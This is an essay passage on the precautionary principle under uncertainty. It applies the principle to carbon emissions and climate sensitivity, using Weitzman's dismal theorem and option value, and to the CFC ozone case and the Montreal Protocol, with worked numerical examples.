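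Such a comparison needs a list of real alternatives. There are usually options besides "go ahead" and "stop", and Turner and Hartzell distinguish several kinds of precaution between these two. People can make the harm less likely, reduce the damage if it occurs, or arrange in advance to repair it. The comparison also needs some agreement about value. Maximin requires only a ranking of the outcomes, but to judge whether a precaution is worth its drawbacks, people have to say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another.

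It also needs some information about likelihood, though not necessarily exact probabilities. *'We simply do not know'* gives the example of a hazard with a probability between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 20,000 and 10 million people exposed. If the hazard is death, between 250 and 500 people would die. Anywhere in that range, a precaution that would itself kill 1,000 people is clearly wrong, and one that would kill 10 is probably right.

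Stewart favours a two-step rule that uses precaution to choose between options when the range of probabilities is too wide to settle the matter. People first keep every option that has the highest expected value under at least one reasonable set of probabilities. Among these they choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Suppose the experts on the dying lake agree on a 10 percent chance that it dies anyway, but put the chance that iron saves it anywhere between 30 and 60 percent. Adding iron then has an expected value of −6.2 throughout, while doing nothing ranges from −4.8 to −8.4. Each option is best somewhere in the range, so both pass the first step. The second step selects the iron, because −6.2 is higher than −8.4. If the experts could not exclude any probabilities, the second step would become ordinary maximin and the authorities would leave the lake alone, so even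 a rough estimate can reverse the cautious choice.

Finally, people need to know what they would learn from each option. Randall argues that a good precaution should both protect against the threat and produce evidence about it, and that people should require less evidence before adopting a precaution the more they are likely to learn from it. A temporary limit on an activity can do both if measurements continue in the meantime. If a ban also stops the research, people will know no more when they review it than when they imposed it.

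## Burning fossil fuels

The planetary experiment that Revelle and Suess wrote about is an unintended result of burning fossil fuels for heat, electricity and transport, which releases carbon dioxide. A government that is wary of a new technology can refuse to permit it without taking away anything people depend on. It is too late to do that with fossil fuels, as in Collingridge's control dilemma, and caution now means giving up something people already rely on. People who want to cut emissions quickly and people who want to wait can therefore both call their policy cautious. Much of their dispute is about how to act without knowing exactly how much the planet will warm.

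### Carbon dioxide, temperature and climate sensitivity

The air contained an average of 426.8 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2025, 53 percent more than in 1750, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reported in *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026). The Global Carbon Project, an international group that tallies the world's annual emissions, expects emissions from fossil fuels to fall by 0.4 percent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. In *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), it attributes the fall to the growth of solar and wind power and to the Iran conflict, which has reduced oil use. Deforestation and other changes in land use bring the expected total to 43.3 billion tonnes, more than in any earlier year, according to Katz-Rosene's *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* (2026).

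The planet was 1.43 ± 0.13 °C warmer in 2025 than in 1850–1900, according to the WMO's *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026). Some of the difference is natural year-to-year variation. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh et al., 2026) estimates the human contribution at 1.37 °C, growing by 0.27 °C per decade, which matches the fastest rate in the instrumental record. It attributes this rate to record greenhouse gas emissions and to cleaner air, which contains fewer of the particles that reflect sunlight. The WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) puts warming for January to September 2026 at 1.47 °C, which does not include the latest effects of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that releases heat from the ocean.

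Future warming depends on emissions and on climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually causes. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave a best estimate of 3 °C for climate sensitivity, with a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C.

High values of climate sensitivity are harder to exclude than low ones because sensitivity equals *F*/*λ*. Here *F* is the extra heat that a doubling of carbon dioxide traps, about 3.9 watts per square metre, and *λ* is the extra heat the Earth radiates to space for each degree of warming. If *λ* is 1.6, sensitivity is 2.4 °C. Lowering *λ* to 1.3, 1.0 and 0.7 raises sensitivity to 3.0, 3.9 and 5.6 °C. Equal errors in *λ* therefore extend the range much further upwards than downwards.

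Past climates can help narrow the range. About three million years ago, in the Pliocene, the air held roughly as much carbon dioxide as today. Recent reconstructions make that period about 4 °C warmer than pre-industrial times, a degree more than scientists had thought, which seemed to imply a sensitivity of 4.8 °C. Cooper, Armour and colleagues tested this inference with five atmospheric models in *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming* (2026). They ran each model with the Pliocene's pattern of ocean temperatures and again with the pattern that a modern doubling of carbon dioxide would produce. All five showed higher sensitivity with the Pliocene pattern. Smaller ice sheets and different land surfaces had warmed the Southern Ocean and the North Atlantic especially strongly, which reduced the low clouds that reflect sunlight. After correcting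 for this difference, they estimated modern sensitivity at 2.8 °C, with a 90 percent range of 2.1 to 4.0 °C.

Warming grows with the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, so a rise of 53 percent has about 61 percent of the effect of a doubling. If the concentration stayed at its present level, it would eventually cause 1.3 to 2.5 °C of warming on Cooper's range, not counting other gases and particles.

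Satellite measurements are evidence against low climate sensitivity. The gap between the heat the Earth absorbs and the heat it gives off has grown since 2001, and *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint* (Myhre, Hodnebrog and Loeb, 2025) found that models with low sensitivity fail to reproduce this trend. Another team used such measurements to estimate how much the Earth's surface will have warmed by the time carbon dioxide doubles, before the oceans fully adjust. Their best estimate is 2.25 °C, compared with the IPCC's 1.8 °C, according to bne IntelliNews' *The world is on track to warm 25% more*. The climate scientist Drew Shindell told the same outlet that he was not yet convinced that radiation trends are a good test of a model. Recent work has weakened the case for both very low and very high sensitivity, but the top of the remaining range is still nearly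 twice the bottom.

### Doubt as a reason to cut emissions

In *Climate models and precautionary measures*, Norman, Read and colleagues (2015) argue that governments should cut emissions even if there are no reliable climate models. People would still know that they have only one planet, that they are pushing its atmosphere into a state with no track record, and that large doses of almost anything do disproportionately more harm than small ones. Norman and colleagues think that anyone who denies the harm should therefore bear the burden of proof. People who distrust climate models often conclude instead that governments should wait for better ones.

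The argument that uncertainty is a reason to act depends on damage rising faster than warming. The table compares three forecasts that all average 3 °C of warming. Where a forecast has two outcomes, they are equally likely.

| Possible warming | Average damage if it grows as *T* | as *T*² | as *T*³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 °C for certain | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 2 °C or 4 °C | 3 | 10 | 36 |
| 1 °C or 5 °C | 3 | 13 | 63 |

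If damage is proportional to warming, the spread of possible warming doesn't affect expected damage. If damage grows as the square of warming, expected damage equals the square of the average warming plus the variance, so more uncertainty around the same average raises expected damage. It also raises the benefit of reducing warming. A policy that reduces warming by 10 percent in every case reduces damage by 19 percent, which is 1.7 units if warming is certain to be 3 °C and 2.5 units if it is equally likely to be 1 °C or 5 °C.

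Whether real damage accelerates as the planet warms is an empirical question. *Why Scientists Retired the Dire Climate Scenario Used for Over a Decade* (New York Times, 2026) cites figures from a United Nations assessment. At 2 °C the world could lose most of its coral reefs, and another 410 million city dwellers could face water scarcity. At 3 °C flood damage could triple without adaptation, and more than a quarter of known land species could face a high risk of extinction. These figures are consistent with accelerating damage, but they measure different kinds of harm, so nobody can calculate an exponent from them.

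In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) add the possibility of ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery. The less someone trusts a model, the wider the range of outcomes they should consider, both good and bad. But this wider range lowers the chance of survival, because extra prosperity in the good cases cannot make up for extinction in the bad ones. They conclude that scepticism about climate models "should lead to more precautionary policies".

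Read contrasts this uncertainty with a gambler's in an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine. A gambler draws balls from a bag of 25 red and 25 black and can bet on the next colour. Waiting makes sense, because each ball drawn improves the odds the gambler can calculate for the next. With the climate, nobody knows what was in the bag to begin with, and drawing from it may change the contents. Read thinks people in that situation should act to reduce the uncertainty itself.

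The argument fails if the doubt also lowers the average warming expected. Suppose a sceptic replaces a certain 3 °C with an even chance of 0 °C or 4 °C. The spread is wider, but the average falls to 2 °C, and the average damage, measured as the square of the warming, falls from 9 to 8. Taleb and colleagues assumed a constant average when they drew their graph. Someone who thinks the models overestimate warming rejects that assumption and has to support the lower average with evidence, which the satellite trend makes harder.

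It also fails where damage levels off. If 2 °C of warming kills a reef, 3 °C does it no more harm, so an even chance of 1 °C or 3 °C is better for that reef than a certain 2 °C. Taleb and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty hardly matters where tails are thin. Raising a chance of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰, for example, multiplies it by ten billion but leaves it negligible.

Sunstein's objection applies here too, since a sudden ban on fossil fuels could cause famine. Read does not apply the precautionary principle when every option risks ruin, or when none does. Slow cuts avoid most of this problem, because governments can see the effects and adjust. Whether warming threatens ruin is disputed. In a reply to Taleb's paper, the climatologist Judith Curry (2015) asked whether warming is a global threat of ruin or a set of local threats. If it does not threaten global ruin, the case for cuts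 can still rest on the table above, but people then have to weigh the benefits of cuts against their drawbacks in the ordinary way. Norman and colleagues support cuts but do not say how large they should be.

If uncertainty strengthens the case against burning fossil fuels, reducing that uncertainty can weaken it. Assuming damage grows with the square of warming, lowering the top of the climate sensitivity range from 5 to 4 °C reduces the damage there from 25 to 16 units. *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that modellers have also lowered their highest scenario for 2100 from 4.6 to 3.3 °C, because the old one wrongly assumed that coal use would grow and renewables would stay expensive. This second reduction is less secure because, according to Katz-Rosene, actual emissions are currently above all the main new scenarios, including the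 one called "High".

### The dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the true average might be infinite, unlike all the averages so far.

Weitzman's argument concerns fat tails, which Taleb and colleagues illustrate with weight and wealth. Adding one person to a crowd hardly changes its average weight, because no one weighs as much as ten average adults, but adding a billionaire can completely change its average wealth. Weitzman thought the probability distribution for climate damage resembles that of wealth, because people have little experience of large warming and must estimate the spread of possible outcomes as well as the average. Averaging over many candidate distributions with different spreads can produce a fat tail even if each candidate has a thin one. *The case(?) for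 climate change alarmism* (Curry, 2011) quotes his remark that it is hard to infer "the probabilities of events far outside the usual range of experience". From the studies available at the time, Weitzman inferred about a 5 percent chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 7 °C and a 1 percent chance that it exceeds 10 °C.

In a simple form of the theorem, the chance that warming exceeds *T* falls as *T*^−*k* and damage grows as *T*^*m*. Each time *T* doubles, the probability shrinks by a factor of 2^*k* and the damage grows by a factor of 2^*m*. The range from 4 to 8 °C therefore contributes 2^(*m*−*k*) times as much to expected damage as the range from 2 to 4 °C, and the contribution changes by the same factor with each further doubling, without end. If *m* is less than *k*, the contributions shrink and add up to a finite total. If *m* is equal to or greater than *k*, they stay the same or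 grow, and expected damage is infinite.

As an equation, let warming be at least *T*₀ and let the chance of exceeding *T* be (*T*₀/*T*)^*k*. Then

expected damage = ∫ *T*^*m* · *k* *T*₀^*k* *T*^(−*k*−1) d*T*, taken from *T*₀ to infinity,

which equals *k* *T*₀^*m* / (*k* − *m*) when *m* < *k*, and is infinite when *m* ≥ *k*. With *T*₀ = 2 °C and *k* = 4, there is a 6 percent chance of more than 4 °C and a 0.4 percent chance of more than 8 °C. Expected damage is 8 if *m* is 2, 32 if *m* is 3, and infinite if *m* is 4.

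Weitzman's own version, which concerns welfare, uses the standard economic assumption that each further loss of consumption hurts people more the poorer they already are, with no limit as consumption approaches zero. A fat tail then makes the expected loss of welfare infinite, so under a cost-benefit analysis, people should give up almost everything today to reduce it.

William Nordhaus, who built one of the first economic models of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only in the special case where the tail is very fat and losses are unlimited. He argued that real losses are limited because people can lose no more than everything they have. Under the same assumptions, people would also have to spend without limit to remove a minute chance of any other total disaster, such as an asteroid impact, which nobody thinks is reasonable. He added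 that society could learn in the coming decades that things were going badly and respond before the worst happened.

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a similar objection in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011). Once an analyst limits how much an extra loss can hurt, a thin-tailed distribution may justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one, or more, so the shape of the tail alone does not determine how much to spend. He also pointed out that there are other possible catastrophes, such as pandemics and nuclear terrorism, and that people who paid a large share of their income to avert each one would soon have no income left. Ian Martin and Pindyck developed this argument in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), which showed that a society may do best to avert only some catastrophes, even if averting each would pass a cost-benefit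 test on its own.

In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), Weitzman answered that a limit on losses removes the infinity, but the problem remains because the result then depends on where the analyst sets the limit. To illustrate this with the example above, suppose damage stops growing once warming reaches some ceiling.

| Damage grows as | Ceiling at 6 °C | Ceiling at 12 °C | Ceiling at 24 °C | No ceiling |
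|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T*² | 7.6 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8 |
| *T*⁴ | 86 | 131 | 175 | infinite |
| *T*⁶ | 1,600 | 6,800 | 27,500 | infinite |

In the first row the ceiling hardly matters, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis works well. In the last row, doubling the ceiling roughly quadruples expected damage. No observation could establish where the ceiling belongs, so a precise-looking estimate would mostly reflect the analyst's guess about it. *Climate Models as Economic Guides*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, makes a related criticism that the usual ways of measuring uncertainty in such models understate it.

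Weitzman thought most remote threats, such as asteroids, were either much less likely than a climate catastrophe or easier to deal with in time. He wanted economists to stop presenting their estimates as if extreme outcomes made little difference, and to seriously consider paying for insurance against them, though he did not recommend unlimited spending.

Weitzman's critics are right that nobody can act on an infinite sum, but he is also right that a finite one may be just as uninformative. The evidence determines which row of the table is closest to the truth, and it has changed since 2009. Weitzman gave climate sensitivity a 5 percent chance of exceeding 7 °C. The IPCC's 2021 range implies the same chance of exceeding 5 °C, and Cooper's implies the same chance of exceeding 4 °C. If the tail followed a power law, the IPCC's published ranges would correspond to a *k* of about 5.5 and Cooper's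 to about 7.5, so damage would have to grow extremely steeply for the theorem to apply. But this calculation uses only two points on each curve, neither of them in the extreme region that the argument is about.

### What it is worth to wait

Nordhaus's remark about learning introduces a different reason for caution, which is that people may know more later. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, independently showed that this can favour delaying a step that people cannot undo, even if they judge by expected value alone. The argument requires neither infinite losses nor any special fear of the worst case. Waiting lets people use what they learn to decide whether to take the step, which they cannot do once they have taken it. The value of keeping the choice open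 is called option value.

Suppose an irreversible step has a 60% chance of gaining 10 and a 40% chance of losing 12. Anyone who starts late loses 1 in benefits, so delay loses nothing for those who never go ahead.

| | Step is good (0.6) | Step is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | −12 | 1.2 |
| Wait, learn the answer, then decide | 9 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then act | 9 | −13 | 0.2 |

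Acting now has an expected value of 1.2, so an analyst who compared it only with never acting would recommend it. Henry warned against this mistake. Waiting is worth 5.4 if the answer arrives, more than four times as much, because people then avoid the bad case altogether. If the answer does not arrive, the delay reduces the expected value to 0.2. If the answer arrives with probability *q*, waiting is worth 0.2 + 5.2*q*, which exceeds the value of acting now when *q* is above about 19 percent.

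The prospect of learning more about a risk can favour either more or less caution now. *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000), by Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich, models people who consume something that may turn out to be toxic as it builds up. If they expect to know more later, they have a reason to keep the stock low, so that they can make full use of good news. They also have a reason to consume more now, because they can cut back sharply after bad news. Which reason is stronger depends on their attitude to risk. With the utility function that economists use most often, learning favours early restraint only if relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly people dislike risking a given share of their consumption, is below 1. Many climate economists assume a higher value. Defenders of early cuts who argue that science will improve therefore also need to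 show that people could not cut back enough later.

They also need to know how much scientists will learn about climate sensitivity in the coming decades. In *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow*, Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier (2025) simulated future temperature and ocean measurements for worlds with different sensitivities and tested how well a scientist could infer the true value from them. If sensitivity is 3 °C, thirty years of data from 2020 narrow the range of possible warming in 2100 from 1.6 °C to about 0.5 °C. Scientists can estimate a low sensitivity fairly well by the end of the century, but if the true value is about 5 °C, the range in 2100 is still 2.9 °C wide. The warming that distinguishes a high sensitivity from a moderate one comes from the deep ocean, which may take more than two hundred years to respond.

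So waiting is likely to confirm good news but may not confirm bad news in time. The short-term response, which matters most for people alive this century, is easier to learn whatever its value. However, a policy of emitting until the danger to their distant descendants is certain could mean emitting for a very long time.

*Climate change scenarios and risks*, a letter in Physics Today, argues that it is hard to defend spending little for 20 or 30 years and relying on future technology to repair the damage, because the consensus models may be wrong and the outcome may be worse than they predict. This plan might be the cheapest if the models were certain to be right.

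### Carbon in the air and money in equipment

The worked example can be applied to climate policy in two ways, depending on which action is treated as the irreversible step. Pindyck discussed both in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000). The first treats emitting carbon dioxide as the step, because the gas remains in the air for so long that one generation's emissions warm the climate of many later ones. This supports early cuts, which keep the choice open. The second treats the spending needed to cut emissions as the step, because a country that replaces its power stations, furnaces and vehicles cannot get the money back if climate sensitivity turns out to be low. Delay then keeps the choice open, so the same reasoning supports continuing to burn fuel for a while.

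In the 1990s, the case for delaying emissions cuts seemed stronger. Charles Kolstad used a numerical model in *Learning and Stock Effects in Environmental Regulation* (1996) and found that money sunk in equipment affected the best level of cuts more than the persistence of carbon did. The permanence of emissions affects today's decision only if people may later want to remove more carbon than they can. Otherwise, they can correct an early excess by emitting less later.

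That condition now looks much easier to meet. The Global Carbon Project estimates that people can emit another 150 billion tonnes before warming reaches 1.5 °C, less than four years' worth at the current rate. After that, anyone who wants to return below 1.5 °C will have to take carbon dioxide out of the air. Planting forests already removes a good deal, but deforestation more than cancels this out, and all newer methods together offset less than 30 minutes of the world's annual fossil emissions. (Deliberate cooling, which the section on solar geoengineering discusses, would lower the temperature without removing the carbon.)

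The possible losses also differ in size and duration. A country that builds too many wind farms loses at most what it spent on them, and they wear out within a few decades, whereas emitting too much carbon adds to a harm whose upper limit nobody can state. This favours giving more weight to the risk from emissions, but it does not justify scrapping every working furnace at once, since that money could not then be spent on other dangers.

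Investment in fossil fuel equipment is also hard to reverse. A new coal power station ties up capital for decades, and its owners will resist closing it early, so the irreversibility of investment and the irreversibility of emissions both count against building it. The two conflict most over existing plants with many years left to run. When an old plant needs replacing, any replacement ties up capital, so the fear of wasting it is no longer a reason to choose coal.

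People have also learned things from some early spending that they would not have learned by waiting. Manufacturers found out how cheap solar panels would become by making them, which observing the climate could not have shown. Solar and wind power, together with electric vehicles, now meet two thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand, according to the Global Carbon Project. A country that had put off all investment until scientists agreed on climate sensitivity would have saved some money, but it would have had to decide without knowing how much the alternative to fossil fuels costs.

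## Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases made of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, are the best-known example of a planetary experiment that people stopped in time. Industry used them for more than forty years before anyone suspected that they could damage the ozone layer. Within thirteen years of the first scientific warning, governments agreed to limit them. Carbon dioxide emissions, by contrast, are still close to their peak almost seventy years after Revelle and Suess described them as an experiment.

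### A gas that passed every test

In the 1920s refrigerators used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride as coolants. All three are poisonous, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, who was working for General Motors, looked for a nonflammable, nontoxic replacement and chose a CFC, later sold as Freon. He demonstrated it to the American Chemical Society in 1930 by inhaling some and blowing out a candle. Manufacturers later used CFCs in air conditioners, foam, solvents and, above all, spray cans.

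The strong version of the precautionary principle would probably not have stopped Midgley. He could show that the gas posed none of the dangers anyone could name, and nobody could have foreseen the danger to ozone. Decision theorists call this ignorance, and shifting the burden of proof does not help when neither side knows what to test for.

CFCs hardly react with anything, which made them safe in a kitchen but also keeps them from breaking down outdoors. In 1971 the British scientist James Lovelock took a sensitive detector on a voyage to Antarctica and found CFCs in the air throughout the trip. The amount roughly matched the total that factories had ever released. Like Revelle, he saw a research opportunity, since an inert gas is useful for tracing how air moves. In 1973 he wrote that the compounds posed "no conceivable hazard".

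### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, 15 to 30 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wanted to know what eventually happened to the CFCs that Lovelock had found. They published their answer in *Nature* in June 1974.

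Nothing in the lower atmosphere removes CFCs, so the gases slowly mix upwards. High in the stratosphere, ultraviolet light is strong enough to break a chlorine atom (Cl) off the molecule. The chlorine then reacts with ozone (O₃) and with single oxygen atoms (O):

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together the two reactions turn an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom is unchanged and can repeat the process. It may destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it forms a compound that doesn't react with ozone, such as hydrogen chloride. A small amount of CFCs can therefore destroy a much larger amount of ozone, and the damage continues for decades after production stops because the gases last about 50 to 100 years.

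### Acting before the evidence was complete

Chemical companies correctly objected that nobody had measured any loss of ozone. Oregon nevertheless passed a ban on CFC spray cans in 1975, and the United States banned most of them in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. Manufacturers could comply easily by switching to other propellants or to pumps, which often saved them money. But other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was again close to its 1974 level.

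Meanwhile the threat seemed to shrink. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that continued production would eventually destroy about 7 percent of the ozone layer. It raised the figure to more than 16 percent in 1979, then lowered it to between 5 and 9 percent in 1982 and between 2 and 4 percent in 1984. These reports gave some reason to wait for better science.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their station had fallen by about 40 percent since the mid-1970s. No model had predicted this. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its data-processing software had flagged them as probable errors.

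The models had missed the ozone hole because they included only reactions between gases. During the Antarctic winter, the strong winds of the polar vortex trap very cold air over the continent, and clouds form in it. Two chlorine compounds that are harmless to ozone react with each other on the surface of the cloud particles and release chlorine gas (Cl₂). When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone. The cycle described earlier would run slowly at this height because single oxygen atoms are scarce. But pairs of ClO molecules can combine and then break apart in sunlight, which frees their chlorine to destroy more ozone.

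Chemists had proposed parts of this explanation by 1987, but other scientists thought that changes in air circulation or solar activity might have caused the hole. Negotiators meeting in Montreal that September largely left the hole out of their discussions. On the 16th they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which committed industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Meanwhile, scientists were sending research aircraft into the hole from southern Chile. They found that ozone fell sharply wherever ClO rose, and announced their first results two weeks after the signing.

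The negotiators had evidence that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. Laboratory work had confirmed that chlorine destroys ozone, and balloon measurements had detected ClO in the stratosphere. The negotiators lacked proof of serious harm, which is the situation the Rio Declaration addressed five years later. They also required a regular review of the science, as More's proactionary principle recommends for any restriction. Governments used the reviews to tighten the treaty in 1990 and 1992, and industrial countries stopped almost all CFC production by 1996.

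### The world without the treaty

Scientists have no second Earth on which CFC production continued, so they have simulated one. In 2009 the atmospheric scientist Paul Newman and colleagues used a model in which chemistry, sunlight and winds affect one another, and assumed that production of ozone-destroying substances grew by 3 percent a year without regulation. In the simulation, global ozone fell 17 percent below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67 percent below it by 2065. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere collapsed in the 2050s because the air there became cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060, the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin had more than doubled in summer at northern mid-latitudes.

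CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases. In 2021 Paul Young and colleagues added the carbon cycle to a similar scenario, reasoning that stronger ultraviolet light would damage plants and leave more carbon dioxide in the air. They estimated that by the end of this century the lost plant growth would have caused 0.5 to 1.0 °C of extra warming, on top of about 1.7 °C from the gases themselves. IISD (2025), a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, credits the original treaty alone with avoiding up to 1 °C of warming by 2050.

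These studies probably overstate what the treaty achieved, because they assume that nobody would have reacted. If ozone had thinned over Europe and North America, governments would surely have cut production at some point. The simulations are better evidence of how large the danger was. They also show that the estimates of the early 1980s described it poorly, partly because they assumed much slower growth and left out the reactions on cloud particles.

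### A slow recovery

The head of the treaty's Ozone Secretariat told delegates in November 2026 that countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) summarises the United Nations assessment of 2022, which projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

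The two most recent ozone holes show how hard it is to judge a planetary experiment from a single year. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. A year later, an unusually strong polar vortex produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring, averaging 25 million square kilometres. In a November statement from NOAA (2026), the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, Newman said the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles (2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels. Scientists at NOAA and NASA still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century.

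One exemption in the treaty could delay the ozone layer's recovery. Factories may still use ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that this use would decline and that only 0.5 percent would escape. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that this use has grown by 163 percent since 2000 and that about 3.6 percent escapes. They estimate that these emissions could delay recovery in the mid-latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11), to about 2073. That date must rest on a different measure of recovery from the UN's 2040, so the length of the delay is more useful than the date.

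Air measurements have also exposed cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. A treaty on a gas that mixes through the whole atmosphere has the advantage that no country can entirely hide its emissions.

### Why the treaty was cheap

Fewer than two dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs, and one of them, DuPont, made about a quarter. These companies could also sell the substitutes, so a ban did not have to put them out of business. Households kept their refrigerators until they wore out, then bought new ones that used a different gas. Fossil fuels have far more producers, many of them governments, and a coal company cannot easily switch to solar power.

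Not all of the substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons existed in advance. DuPont had stopped most of its research on them around 1980, when stricter regulation seemed unlikely, and said in 1986 that it could have them ready in about five years if customers had a reason to pay more. The prospect of a treaty gave customers that reason. As with solar panels, people would not have learned the real price of the substitutes by waiting.

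Even an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favoured the treaty. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the benefits to the United States at about 3.6 trillion dollars, mainly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, and the costs at about 21 billion. If the United States alone had cut its use of CFCs, the benefits would still have been about 1.4 trillion. Few governments have had such a favourable comparison when deciding about the climate. The CFC treaty is therefore little help in judging whether people should follow a precautionary principle when precaution is expensive, the case on which Steel and Gardiner disagree.

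Poorer countries had more time to comply and received help through a fund. In November 2026 the parties gave it 695 million dollars for the next three years, 335 million of which was left over from earlier contributions.

### The substitute that warmed the planet

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs first with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) describes HFCs as very powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a kilogram of the most common HFC warms the planet more than a thousand times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide.

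Replacing the CFC reduced both ozone depletion and warming, although the case seems to support Sunstein because the replacement gas also warms the planet. The CFC warms the planet several times as much per kilogram and lasts about a hundred years in the air, compared with about fourteen for its replacement. The remaining mistake, using another gas that warms the planet, was easier to correct because that gas leaves the air sooner.

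To correct this, governments agreed in 2016 to phase down HFCs under the Kigali Amendment to the same treaty. The 2022 assessment projected that the phase-down would avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. The Ozone Secretariat reported that 25 parties had still not ratified the amendment by July 2026. Measurements also show higher emissions of HFC-23, an especially potent gas, than countries report, and at their November meeting the parties asked scientists to investigate the gap.

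### Is the case typical?

The success was partly luck. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, Paul Crutzen, who shared the chemistry prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry might have made these compounds with bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently, instead of chlorine. He thought an ozone hole might then have appeared everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it. People noticed the real problem early partly because the first damage was severe, sudden and over Antarctica, where almost nobody lives.

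*EEA draws key lessons from history on using precaution in policy-making* (2002) presents *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a European Environment Agency report on 14 cases, including CFCs, asbestos and "mad cow" disease. In every case, early warnings existed and authorities failed to prevent the harm. The collection therefore shows that ignoring warnings can be disastrous, but not how often warnings are right. An article for the Cambridge Network, a British business association, objected that none of the cases is completely clear-cut and that some responses may have been too extreme.

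The editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution and found none suitable. For the second volume, in 2013, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts. Their paper, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, lists 88 cases that somebody had called excessive regulation. A case counted as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted and later science had shown with at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the suspected risk did not exist. The counts below are based on their list.

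| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 | mobile phones and cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | nuclear power |
| The precaution involved a trade-off between risks | 6 | nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | saccharin |

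As late as 1994, critics listed the destruction of the ozone layer as a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner classify it as a real risk. They identify four false alarms: saccharin, food irradiation, a feared return of a maize disease in 1971 and a feared swine flu epidemic in 1976. The swine flu alarm did the most harm. The US government vaccinated 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and by mid-December it had reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was several times as common among vaccinated people as among others.

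Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. Their review weakens the critics' argument, since most of the examples the critics chose did not qualify as false alarms, but it does not establish how common false alarms are. Most of the 88 cases came from four books and reports, not from a random sample of warnings. The method also never counts an unresolved case as a false alarm. Of the 32 cases clearly judged real or false, one in eight was false. If half of the unresolved cases involved regulation and eventually proved harmless, the share would rise to 20 in 64, or almost a third.

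The definition also leaves out harm from alarms that regulators rejected. After the MMR scare, fewer British parents had their children vaccinated, although health authorities kept recommending the vaccine. Even a perfect count of how often people were wrong about past alarms could not settle a new case, because it would leave out how much was at stake.

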